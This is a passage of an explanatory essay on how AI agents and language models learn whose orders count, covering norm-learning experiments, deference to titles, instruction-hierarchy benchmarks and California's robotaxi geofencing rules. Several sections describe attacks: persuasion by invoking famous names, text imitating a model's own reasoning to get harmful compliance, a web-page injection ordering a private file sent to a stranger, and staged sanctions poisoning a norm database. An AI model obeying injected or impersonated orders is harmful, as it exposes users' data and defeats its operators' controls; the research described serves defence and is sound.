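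Together, the two experiments come close to the test for appropriate deference. The title and the style of announcement stay the same, but the community treats the person making the announcement differently. An agent that responded only to the title would act the same way in both experiments. Sarkar and colleagues' newcomer acted differently, so it had learned something it couldn't have learned by copying a reaction to appearance.

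Skymeadow is a much easier place to learn whose rules count than a real town is. The villagers are programmed to agree, and they never change sides or criticize the wrong person. Sarkar and colleagues didn't test a village split between two chieftains, or one that deposed its chieftain halfway through. They ran each version only three times. They acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't study why villagers would bother to punish anyone.

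The criticism is also unusually informative. In one example, a villager is disappointed by a neighbor's "continued disobedience of Chieftain Ophilia's guidance", which nearly tells the newcomer whose rules count. A driver who honks doesn't name the rule or the authority behind it. The reasons villagers give can be misleading. In a published transcript, four characters object to apples because the elders taught them to value diversity, and then all four pick bananas.

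### Practice with pointless rules

In Skymeadow, it makes no difference whether everyone picks apples or bananas, so a rule requiring either one would be arbitrary. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reported in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (January 2022) that arbitrary rules can help a group learn useful ones.

In their game, eight agents at a time collect berries worth four points each. One kind is poisonous, and a hundred steps after an agent eats it, every further berry is worth only one point to that agent. The delay makes it hard for agents to connect the loss with the poisonous berry.

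A taboo makes the connection easier to learn. Any agent that eats a poisonous berry gets a mark that the other agents can see. An agent that is zapped loses 35 points. The agent that zaps it loses 20 points if the target is unmarked and gains 15 if the target is marked. A poisoned agent loses three points per berry, so it would have to eat 12 more berries to lose about as much as it does from one punishment, which can come almost immediately after it eats the poisonous berry.

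Köster and colleagues compared groups with no taboo, groups with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and groups that also had a taboo on a harmless berry, which they call a "silly rule". An earlier manuscript of the study, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), gives more of the statistics. The agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry without a taboo, learned to with one, and did so better with two. In three of ten training periods, all before the end, the groups with the silly rule also earned significantly more than those with only the useful taboo. One of these three differences is no longer significant after correction for the ten comparisons.

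The explanation is that enforcement is a general skill. Agents chase violators and aim the beam the same way whichever rule was broken, so more taboos give them more practice. Better enforcement then helps everyone learn what to avoid. Among the groups with one taboo, those that punished more in early training spent less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.50) and could be due to chance.

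Practising punishment lowers the group's score. Even when an agent punishes a marked offender, the offender loses 35 points and the punisher gains 15, so the group loses 20. This may be why the silly rule didn't raise earnings throughout training.

These agents can't tell a useful taboo from a silly one, because breaking either has the same immediate result. This can be an advantage, because it lets them follow useful rules without understanding them, as people do. Köster and colleagues mention that many cultures, often without knowing why it matters, soak maize in an alkaline solution, which prevents long-term harm to health. But an agent that learned this way would pick up a harmful rule just as readily.

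The study also doesn't address who may make rules. The experimenters chose the taboos and the game marked violators, so no agent could pose as the rule-making authority. Köster and colleagues compare this setup to medieval Iceland, where a "law speaker" could declare an act unlawful but ordinary citizens carried out the punishment.

### Language models as newcomers

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current language models can learn a hidden rule from sanctions. The model enters a simulated place as a newcomer, such as a café where it might have to order at the counter and then leave. The community has one of 50 arbitrary rules, such as leaving only by the left door or queuing in a zigzag. Anyone who breaks the rule is briefly marked with a red X that everybody can see. The model has 200 steps to work out the rule, and then has to complete new tasks without breaking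 it. The table gives the share of tests in which it did both.

| Newcomer | Success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| Best reinforcement learning agent, trained from scratch | 12.7% |
| Best human result for each rule | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% |

The human figure overstates how well a typical participant did, because it uses the best result on each of 25 rules rather than the average participant's. In the last row, GPT-5.6 Sol did about twice as well when it knew the rule, so it had more trouble discovering the rule than obeying it. The models applied what they learned fairly well in new places, where Claude Opus 5 still succeeded 51.3% of the time.

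The models learned mostly from their own punishments, less from other agents' punishments, and almost nothing from watching others behave correctly. At one point, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred a rule that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw others break it 173 times without punishment, but dropped the rule only after being punished itself. Learning this way would be dangerous where a single violation can cause serious harm, as when a driver fails to stop for a school bus.

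The best of four training methods raised a small model's success on new rules from zero to 13.7%, but the model still barely learned from what happened to others.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) found another weakness. In their experiments, a group of language models discusses difficult exam questions. A newcomer must follow a hidden rule about wording to see the others' reasoning, and gets only "No response" if it breaks the rule. One rule requires a smiley, and another requires the made-up word "plok" in place of "therefore".

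Newcomers that could only look back at past discussions mostly failed to learn the rule, even with a model from the Claude Sonnet family. Adding a component designed to infer and apply rules helped a lot. But when group members also had harmless quirks that nobody enforced, the newcomers copied those too. The rule recorded by one component included both the required symbol and three of the quirks. This is another example of causal confusion, with the quirks playing the same role as the brake light in the earlier example.

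Wynn and colleagues then made copying interfere with the task. They limited answers to 200 words and gave the other members long-winded quirks, such as opening with a sonnet. The newcomers copied these quirks anyway and often had no room left to give the answer or follow the real rule. With the component that had worked best, based on Gemma 4 31B, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half. Children also copy pointless actions, but they do it less when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

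*NormGym* gives a more encouraging result. Li and colleagues took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the rule. But these rules were already easy for it, and a red X identifies an offense more clearly than silence does. The two studies are compatible if stronger models can ignore irrelevant habits when the sanctions are clear, though sanctions on a real street are often unclear.

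### Followed and legitimate authorities

Even a perfect norm learner would find out only whose orders people obey and enforce, not who has a legitimate right to give them. Suppose a gang closes a street and threatens any driver who enters. Every driver turns around, and the sanctions for disobedience are severe, so a norm learner would conclude that the gang is in charge. A self-driving car should probably turn around too, for its passengers' safety, but it shouldn't obey if the gang then orders it to block an ambulance.

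An authority can also be legitimate but ignored. Sarkar and colleagues counted it as a success when the newcomer ignored the chieftain whom nobody followed, but their setup doesn't establish whether the villagers were right to ignore her. If she was the lawful head of the village, the newcomer had learned to join others in defying a legitimate authority. A norm learner would likewise learn to speed past a school if drivers honked at anyone who slowed down. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* raises the related worry that robots trained on examples of accepted behavior may keep outdated norms alive.

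One reply is that acceptance creates authority in the first place, just as it makes Searle's banknote money. This is mostly right for informal customs. If everyone in a café queues in a zigzag and objects when someone doesn't, there is no higher authority to consult. But people accept the police as an institution, so someone who only dresses as a police officer doesn't gain police authority by being obeyed, just as a forged banknote is still a forgery even if every shop in town takes it.

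A better reply is to record punishments for falsely claiming authority. Courts and police forces punish people who impersonate officers, for example, and those punishments are evidence about who may give orders, not just about who gets obeyed. In Skymeadow, villagers criticize one another's harvesting, but nobody punishes a chieftain for claiming a power she doesn't have. An experiment that included such punishments would be a much closer test of entitlement.

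Learning from past sanctions still might not help with strangers. The newcomer in Skymeadow meets the same named chieftains round after round, so it can keep a score for each. A self-driving car may encounter a particular police officer only once, for half a minute. To use what it has learned, it has to decide what type of person it is facing, which brings back the problem of impostors in uniform.

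Norm learning works better for authorities that last, such as a road agency or a type of sign. A car could learn that drivers face sanctions for passing a school bus but not for ignoring a "Slow down" board that a resident put up.

There is also a risk that an agent will treat punishment as a price. If breaking a rule gains it $G$ points, and it faces a penalty $C$ with probability $q$, it does better on average by breaking the rule whenever

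$$G>qC$$

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 35, the agent obeys if it expects punishment half the time, because $qC$ is 17.5, which is more than the gain. If it expects punishment one time in five, $qC$ is only 7 and it disobeys. The Lubbock drivers behaved in much the same way, turning on red more often when no uniformed figure stood at the corner. Designers can avoid this problem by using sanctions only to learn the rule, then requiring the agent to follow it whether or not anyone is watching. They would still have to decide when safety justifies an exception, since a record of punishments may contain no emergencies.

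### Rare, private and staged sanctions

Real sanctions are much rarer than zaps. Suppose drivers who ignore a closure sign get honked at one time in 50. A classifier trained with the formula above would learn a 2% probability of punishment and, because that is below 50%, would class ignoring the sign as approved behavior. Vinitsky and colleagues treat every missed chance to punish as approval, but on a real road, a driver who doesn't honk may not have noticed the violation.

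Their training procedure partly solves this by averaging the punished and unpunished examples separately, so that both groups count equally whatever their size. A well-trained classifier then marks a behavior as disapproved if it is punished more often than average. If the average rate is one in 100 and ignoring the closure sign is punished one time in 50, the classifier now marks ignoring the sign as disapproved.

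The same correction makes it easier to fake a norm. Suppose a shared database holds 1,000 records of cars stopping for police officers, and impatient drivers honked in five of them. That rate, 0.5%, is below the average of 1%, so the classifier treats stopping as approved. If an attacker adds six records with staged honks, the rate rises to 11 in 1,006, or about 1.1%, and the classifier predicts that people disapprove of stopping for the police. These numbers are invented, but they show that a few staged sanctions can reverse a prediction when real sanctions are rare.

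Attackers may not need a majority in other systems either. The survey *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes experiments in which a committed minority of language-model agents, once large enough, changed the whole population's convention.

The obvious defense is to give more weight to sanctions from people with the right to impose them, so that a police citation counts for more than a honk. The system then has to work out who has that right, which is the entitlement question again, but a company can take several days to check a citation against official records, while a car at a junction has seconds to judge a uniform. However, citations and recalls reach a robotaxi company long after the drive, while the agents in these experiments learn about each sanction immediately.

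Sarkar and colleagues also point out that many real sanctions are private, which leaves each agent with few examples. When Vinitsky and colleagues had agents learn only from sanctions they observed themselves, the groups did better than those without a classifier but worse than those with the full record. For roads, they suggest pooling the evidence, for example by having cars upload dashcam video and sound to a shared database. This could also help cars learn how customs differ between cities. The system would need a way to tell a scolding honk from a warning, which Vinitsky and colleagues think people can usually do from context.

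Pooling can't add punishments that never happened. The more reliably people obey an authority, the fewer punishments there are to learn from. If every driver stops for police officers, for example, nobody is punished for failing to stop. An observer could still learn from the obedience itself, but the models in *NormGym* learned almost nothing from it. Li and colleagues made sure that at least one other agent broke the rule in every learning session.

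## Language models that defer to titles and tone

A language model can learn about rank without punishment, because its training text is full of people answering bosses, doctors and officials. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict this text with the behavioral cloning formula. Employees in the text usually agree with their managers, and patients usually take their doctors' advice, so the model has to learn these patterns to predict the text well.

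Later training may strengthen these tendencies. Developers have people rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, suggest that raters prefer polite, cooperative answers and so accidentally teach models to give in to social pressure. They consider this the most plausible explanation but say they don't know exactly why persuasion works on models.

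Developers also add a ranking called the instruction hierarchy. A chatbot receives all its input as one stream of text, with special markers around each part. The system message comes from the company that runs the chatbot, the user message comes from the person typing, and tool output is material the model has fetched, such as a web page. The system message outranks the user message, and the model may use information from tool output but should not follow instructions in it. If a shop's system message forbids discounts and a customer asks for one, the model should refuse. In 2024, Eric Wallace and others trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on invented conflicts of this kind, and OpenAI's published rules for its models gave developers priority over users.

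This should make entitlement easier to judge than it is on the road, where anyone can buy a reflective vest. Only the company's software can insert the real markers, so a model that relied on them would treat a customer the same whether or not they claimed to be the chief executive.

### The system message against the user

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of the ranking in *Control Illusion*. They combined 100 everyday tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, with six pairs of incompatible demands, such as writing at least ten sentences and writing fewer than five. They put one demand in the system message and the other in the user message with the task, then swapped the two, for 1,200 tests in all. A program checked the answers.

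The table gives the share of answers that met the system message's demand. For comparison, the first column shows how often each model met a single demand that nothing contradicted. In the last column, the system message also told the model that it must always follow the demand.

| Model | One demand alone | System against user | With added emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% |
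| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% |

The models could clearly follow these demands, so an inability to count sentences does not explain their low scores under conflict. Some answers met neither demand, for example by mixing two languages. The models also had biases unrelated to rank, such as a tendency in all six to choose lowercase over capitals.

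The two OpenAI models did best, which Geng and colleagues attribute to hierarchy training. GPT-4o pointed out the conflict in 12% of its answers, and in those answers it almost never obeyed only the user. The other models either mentioned the conflict less often or, like the Llama models, often obeyed the user even after mentioning it.

All these models date from 2024, and the conflicts were about format, such as whether to write four sentences or ten. Getting the length wrong hurts nobody, but a company that can't get a chatbot to keep to a sentence limit has little reason to trust it with a rule about customers' private data.

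### CEOs, interns and majorities

When Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) published the final version of *Control Illusion*, it included a test of social rank. Both demands now went in the user message. One came from a CEO and the other from an intern, or one from the journal *Nature* and the other from a personal blog, or one from a majority of experts and the other from a minority. They scored each model by

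$$\text{adherence}=\frac{R_1}{R_1+R_2}$$

where $R_1$ is the share of answers that met only the higher-ranked demand and $R_2$ the share that met only the lower-ranked one. Answers that met neither drop out.

| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | Journal over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
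| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social rank influences models more than the system and user roles do. In their table, every model's social scores are higher than its system score. But each demand was given both ranks in turn, so a model that ignored rank would score 50%. Qwen's 54% for the CEO is therefore almost no effect, and Claude followed the intern more often than the CEO. Only the majority clearly influenced all three models. The strongest result in the table is that models favored the user message over the system message, perhaps partly because the user message also contained the task.

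The test also never set the two kinds of authority against each other. If a user writes that the CEO requires one thing and an intern requires another, a good assistant should normally go with the CEO. It would be a mistake to let a CEO whom the user mentions override the system message, but these tests don't measure how often models do this.

In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran both tests on three open models. Between 31% and 61% of answers met the demand of the socially higher-ranked source, while only 7% to 18% met the system message's demand when the task appeared once. Answers that met neither demand count as failures, so a score of 50% no longer means that a model is indifferent.

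### Inside a small model

*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B, using an enlarged set of 120,000 conflicts. Zeng trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to predict which demand the model would follow. The probes predicted this well from activity in the early layers. The patterns that predicted the outcomes of the three social conflicts resembled one another but had almost nothing in common with the pattern for system–user conflicts, so the model apparently did not process the system role as another form of social authority.

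Zeng also measured how much each demand contributed to the first word of the answer. If $C_A$ is the total contribution from the words of the higher-ranked demand and $C_B$ the total from the lower-ranked one, the higher-ranked demand's share is

$$S_A=\frac{C_A}{C_A+C_B}$$

The system message had at least as large a share as the user in only 6.5% of cases, whereas an expert majority had at least as large a share as the minority in 71%. The low score doesn't mean that the model failed to register a conflict, because the two demands pushed in opposite directions in 26% of system–user cases, compared with 16% of majority–minority cases. When they did, the system message prevailed only about 11% of the time, while the majority prevailed 72% of the time.

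Zeng then tried to give the system message the influence of a majority by adding the difference between the two activity patterns. The answers got shorter whether the system or the user had asked for short ones. The trial used only one question, about the capital of China, so it is weak evidence of a general effect.

Later attempts had more success. According to *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a more careful adjustment raised the same model's obedience to the system message from 13% to 53%, in a test of four conflicts. Zeng and colleagues got further by editing how much each word counts. In a language model, units called attention heads combine information from earlier words. Each word $t$ contributes a vector $\mathbf v_t$ with a weight $\alpha_t$, and the edit multiplies this by a further number $m_t$:

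$$\mathbf o=\sum_t \alpha_t\,m_t\,\mathbf v_t$$

Zeng and colleagues set the multiplier above one for the system message's instruction, below one for the user's conflicting instruction, and at exactly one for everything else. They applied it only in attention heads where the user's words had outweighed the system's. This raised obedience to the system message from at most 18% to between 70% and 92%. Reversing the multipliers cut obedience to CEOs, experts and majorities to between 8% and 23%.

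So these models could already obey the system message, but their training had given it too little weight. The edit doesn't teach a model who is entitled to give orders, though, because something outside the model has to mark which words should count for more.

### Asking in a famous name

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether a famous name could get a model to do something it would normally refuse. GPT-4o mini agreed to insult the user 32% of the time when the user said that someone with no knowledge of AI had promised it would help. It agreed 72% of the time when the user attributed the promise to a world-famous AI developer.

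The developer had no more right than the stranger to decide what the model should do. He was also absent, and the user only reported what he had supposedly promised. This is similar to Bickman's fake guard, except that the user relied on a claim instead of a costume.

The 2026 study by Meincke and colleagues tested a more serious request, for help making regulated drugs, on three newer models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. It covered seven principles of persuasion and six substances, with 500 conversations for each combination and 126,000 in total. Invoking a famous scientist raised compliance from 25% to 35%. All seven principles together raised it from 35.3% to 51.3%.

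Authority had one of the smaller effects, whereas getting the model to agree to an easier request first raised compliance from 47% to 83%. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the techniques by these results, because the size of each effect depended heavily on the wording. The authority prompts also set up a short role-play in which the scientist appears in person, so some of the extra compliance may have come from the better story.

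The smaller effect doesn't prove that models have become less deferential either, because both the request and the models changed between the studies. The newer models sometimes identified the tactic in their written reasoning, and in one condition a model described the user as trying to "butter me up". But every principle still raised compliance in all three models, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant.

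### Credentials or instructions

Barkett's (2026) master's thesis at Columbia University, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, gives the best reason to doubt that models simply copy human deference. Barkett had two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, rate how positive a movie review was. Each copy then received a description of its partner and both ratings, and could change its own rating. Barkett counted a copy as deferring if it moved its rating toward its partner's.

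In a pilot, one copy had better credentials and more expertise than the other. The low-status copy deferred only 6 percentage points more often than the high-status one, a gap that could easily be due to chance ($p=.23$). For the main experiment, Barkett called one copy a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", and stated whose judgment took precedence. The junior copy deferred in 59% of trials and the senior one in 24%, a gap of 35 points. When the copies had equal status, they deferred in 44% and 43% of trials.

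Barkett's explanation is that a credential is only information about a partner, while a statement about whose judgment prevails is an instruction, which models learn to follow. If that is right, the junior copy was behaving well, because the person entitled to direct it had used the system prompt to put its partner in charge. Milgram's volunteers similarly obeyed a fellow participant more often when the experimenter had put him in charge.

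The thesis can't fully establish this. The second version added grand titles and a statement of precedence together, so either could have produced the effect. A cleaner experiment would test each separately. The pilot didn't detect an effect of credentials ($p = .23$), but there may still be one.

Barkett also paired GPT-4.1-nano with the older GPT-3.5-turbo and concluded that differences in ability matter more than status. With equal status, both models deferred in more than three quarters of trials. Both models' deference rose, perhaps simply because they disagreed more often. A model can defer only if its partner's rating is different, and two different models probably disagree more often than two copies of one model do.

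Other experiments found that credentials matter even when nobody tells the model to defer. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions along with a group's unanimous answer, and that answer was wrong half the time. On a reading test, the models followed wrong answers 36.5% of the time when they came from nine experts and 16.0% of the time when they came from nine other language models. Friends had about as much influence as language models. When an expert and a language model disagreed, the four models seldom changed their original answers, but between 81% and 95% of the changes were toward the expert.

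Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found that models deferred more to sources of higher rank. They gave three small models (8 or 9 billion parameters) questions from medical licensing exams and added a wrong hint attributed to a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. The physician's hint cut accuracy to 15% for Llama, 29% for Qwen and 34% for Gemma. The same hint from a first-year student had almost no effect.

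The size of that drop is uncertain because Joswin and colleagues give the starting accuracy as roughly 60%, but also say they tested only questions that the models first answered correctly, which would make it 100%. This doesn't affect the order of the four ranks. Asking the models to reason first didn't reliably help. In one case, Gemma correctly worked out all the expected test results and then chose the physician's answer, which contradicted them.

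Job titles had much less influence than unanimous agreement in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026). Four small models answered a question, saw the answers of six simulated colleagues and answered again. When the colleagues disagreed among themselves, the models abandoned a correct answer 15.6% of the time. Giving one colleague a title such as team leader raised this to 20.6%. When all six colleagues gave the same wrong answer, without titles, the rate was 62.9%.

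These results fit together fairly well if models treat a title as evidence of who is likely to be right. A physician probably knows more about medicine than a student does, but a team leader has no special insight into a logic puzzle, and a credentialed critic isn't much better than anyone else at judging whether a review is positive. If so, some of the deference is sensible. The medical test makes it look worse than it is, because the physician in that test is always wrong and the model has no way of knowing that.

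A physician's title is a good reason to take her diagnosis seriously, but it doesn't entitle her to change a chatbot's rules. The 2025 and 2026 persuasion experiments suggest that models don't distinguish expertise from the authority to give orders, since naming a famous developer or scientist got them to do things on which fame has no bearing. Barkett is probably right that a clear instruction influences models more than a credential alone, but that doesn't explain why naming someone who gave no instruction more than doubled the rate of insults.

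### Judging the speaker by style

When a user invokes a famous developer, the message still visibly comes from a user. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied a more basic mistake, in which the model attributes text to the wrong speaker. They consider five roles: the system, the user, a tool, the model's private reasoning and its answers to the user. To measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text, they built a "role probe" in three steps.

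1. Take ordinary web text that contains no instructions.
2. Put the same text inside each of the five role markers and run it through the model.
3. Train a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which marker was used.

For each piece of text $t$, the probe then estimates

$$P(\text{role}=r\mid h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the model's internal activity at that point. Because the wording was the same in all five versions, the probe could learn only the traces that the markers leave. If it later responds to wording, the model itself must represent the wording and the marker in much the same way.

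Ye and colleagues ran a conversation about gardening through gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. The probe gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when the markers were correct, 83% when there were no markers, and 85% when the markers attributed the whole conversation to the user. In a larger test on four models, probes still gave text in the style of a user a 76% to 88% probability of being user text when the markers identified it as tool output.

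The researchers then built an attack on this weakness. They added text to a harmful request that imitated the model's own reasoning, as if the model had already decided to comply. Without this text, six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of such requests. Adding it raised the average to about 60%, with individual models ranging from 17% to over 80%. In a second test, they put such text on a web page that the model had to summarize, together with an order to send a private file to a stranger. The models obeyed the order 56% to 70% of the time.

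Style mattered much more than the quality of the argument. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones, but when another model rewrote the added text to keep the argument and remove its characteristic phrasing, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

Role confusion also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues sorted 626 attempts by how strongly the added text registered as the model's own reasoning. Attempts in the lowest-scoring group succeeded 9% of the time, and those in the highest-scoring group succeeded 90% of the time. They found a similar pattern in 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent with the same order, introduced in 212 different ways. The success rate rose from 2% to 70% as the order registered more strongly as coming from the user. The highest scores all came from introductions that attributed the order to the user in plain words.

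The rewriting experiment is good evidence that style causes the confusion rather than merely correlating with it. Rewriting might also have made the text less persuasive in other ways, but the success of absurd arguments suggests that persuasiveness mattered little. The probes cover only four open models of moderate size. There is evidence that the attack worked on OpenAI's closed models, but no direct measurement of their confusion.

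This is an unusually clear case of mimicry, because the models' input contained a reliable marker for user text and they still responded to how the text sounded. Ordinary training is a likely reason. In normal conversations, text with the user's marker also sounds like a user, so a model can predict equally well from either cue.

Ye and colleagues found a related weakness in system messages. The later text appeared in the input, the less strongly it registered as system text, and adding system markers made no difference. This would explain why long system messages tend to lose influence over a model.

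### What hierarchy training has changed

Several groups have since trained models to follow the ranking. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used reinforcement learning, generating new attacks for the model to practice on during training. GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its rate of unsafe behavior fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2026) reports that training models to reason about which instruction ranks higher improved results by about 20 points when instructions conflicted.

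Guo and colleagues warn that such training can teach a model the wrong behavior, for example refusing too many requests. A model that ignored every user would never let a user override the system message, but it would be useless. Tests therefore need to include ordinary requests as well as requests that conflict with the system message.

The training method in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) comes closest to addressing role confusion. In its examples, the system message and the user message each contain a simple instruction for processing the other's text. The system message might tell the model to put the user message inside a pair of tags, while the user message tells it to swap the uppercase and lowercase letters in the system message. The instructions are so similar in style that the model has to use the role markers to tell which one takes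 priority. Two models trained this way improved on four hierarchy tests and did about as well as before on ordinary tasks.

The broadest recent comparison is *IH-Benchmark*, by McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of HiddenLayer, an AI security company. They tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts and 365 ordinary tasks. On average, the models followed the system message over the user 84.6% of the time and the user over tool output 69.6% of the time. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%.

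In the original *Control Illusion* tests, no model averaged more than 46%. The two benchmarks use different conflicts, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a gap this large probably reflects real progress. Most models used to ignore the ranking, and the best ones now nearly always follow it. The newer benchmark dates from July 2026, and flagship models released since then may do better.

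The progress is uneven. *How Language Models Choose Sides*, from August 2026, sorts eight models into three groups: those that favor the system message, those that favor the user, and those unaffected by the markers. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, the system message had more influence on larger models. McCauley and colleagues found that models that resisted users well did not necessarily resist tool output well. Several models were better at refusing an unauthorized action than at ignoring an order to change the facts they reported. Such a model might refuse a web page's instruction to send a file but still pass on the page's false claim to the user.

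A determined attacker could still get past a model that scores 97.8%. If each attempt had an independent 2.2% chance of success, an attacker making 100 attempts would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Failures probably cluster around particular kinds of request, which is better for ordinary users but worse once an attacker has found the right kind. Ye and colleagues argue that many models resist attacks by recognizing familiar ones rather than by telling who is speaking. They point out that human testers often break models that have nearly perfect benchmark scores.

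Even if a model followed the markers perfectly, some questions of authority would remain open. Suppose a hospital instructs a chatbot, in the system message, to discuss certain doses only with physicians, and a user claims to be one. The markers correctly identify the claim as the user's, and the hospital is entitled to set the rule. But the chatbot can't apply the rule without knowing whether the user is a physician, and it has only the user's word for that.

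## Orders that a machine can verify

The hospital could avoid this problem by making physicians log in, so that the chatbot would no longer have to rely on a user's claim to be a physician. An order is verifiable if its recipient can check the sender by something other than appearance, such as a secure channel or a digital signature. If a driverless car made a check like this, wearing a rented uniform would not help someone give it orders.

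### California's emergency geofencing law

California has tried something close to this. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), an official can send a robotaxi company an emergency geofencing message, which directs its driverless cars to leave or avoid an area. The company has two minutes to pass the direction on to its fleet. According to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new autonomous vehicle regulations*, the DMV adopted its own rules on April 28, 2026, and the emergency provisions of both the rules and the law took effect on July 1.

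Emergency dispatchers, police officers and first responders can all send these messages. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* counts fire and ambulance crews as first responders. The list is open-ended, so it might also cover civilian traffic controllers, though neither text names them. The reason for a message must be a sudden, unexpected event that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services, so a planned parade presumably wouldn't qualify.

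The company must give the direction within two minutes, but the cars don't have to be gone by then. At 25 miles per hour, a robotaxi can drive about 0.8 miles in two minutes, so a fire crew may still meet some robotaxis on the way in.

A geofencing message is much more explicit than an officer's arm signal. It identifies the place by address, intersection or coordinates, and must include a duration, which officials can extend. The DMV's first draft would have kept the area off limits until the agency that made the request cleared it. San Francisco's transport agency objected in a June letter, arguing that clearing each order would burden dispatchers and that some roads can reopen before all the responders have left (SFMTA, 2025). The DMV agreed and went back to the law's version (California DMV, *Final Statement of Reasons*).

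If a busy dispatcher forgot about the order, robotaxis would have kept avoiding a safe street under the draft. Under the final rule, a forgotten order can expire while the fire is still burning, and the cars then have to recognize the danger themselves.

The law is vaguer about how a company should know that a message is genuine. Officials can use "commonly available communication methods", which could presumably include a phone call or an email. The law has no step for confirming the sender, though companies may well check carefully on their own. An official who wants to begin sending messages can notify a company, which then has 30 business days to provide the necessary information. They could agree on a password or register a phone number then. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires companies to certify that their cars meet industry standards for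 defending against "false vehicle control commands".

### Officers at the scene

An officer standing beside a robotaxi can instead speak to a person who can immobilize the car, let the officer move it, or move it as the officer directs. Since July 1, each company has had to run an emergency phone line and fit its cars with a two-way voice device, and either one must connect the officer to such a person within 30 seconds.

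As a result, a message to a whole fleet can only be an order to leave or avoid a place, while an order to move one particular car somewhere goes through a person. This difference is sensible, whether or not the legislature intended it.

The 30-second standard is a large change for responders. The Machine Herald (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, describes a 911 dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025. Outsiders can't easily tell how well companies meet the new standard. In a December letter, SFMTA (2025) complained that the DMV relied on companies' own certifications, and asked for monthly figures on response times. SFMTA also mentioned that Zoox, another robotaxi company, had already introduced a voice link, which the city's responders had used.

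### Penalties and the first months

A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which the company must forward to the DMV within 72 hours. The notice carries no fine, and the company can contest it. The DMV's control over permits is probably the stronger threat, because the notices cover violations by a car and the two-minute duty belongs to the company. The DMV can shrink a company's fleet, area or hours, or suspend its permit. It must normally give 30 days' notice, but it can act at once against an "imminent hazard", the term it used when it barred Waymo from freeways.

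California also plans to fine robotaxi companies. Moon (2026) reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that the penalty will apply when a car blocks responders for more than 30 minutes, so a robotaxi that ignored a geofence for ten minutes wouldn't reach the threshold. This is probably the bill that the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance analyzed in July in *SB 1246* (2026), which has the same threshold and sets civil penalties of up to $5,000 or $10,000 per violation.

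There is little public evidence of how well geofencing has worked. The first big test could have come on July 4, 2026, three days after the law took effect. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) describes dozens of Waymos stuck in gridlock after a fireworks show in San Francisco, several with flat batteries. Waymo told Gazetteer SF, in *Take me Waymo, I'm home*, that unplanned road closures had contributed and that it had worked closely with the city's emergency operations center. It isn't clear whether anyone sent a geofencing message that night, so the incident may not be evidence of how well geofencing works.

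ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reports that responders were still raising concerns about blocked routes that month. According to KFYI's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026), the federal regulator told companies to make changes by the end of July to stop their cars from blocking responders.

### How a car could check a signature

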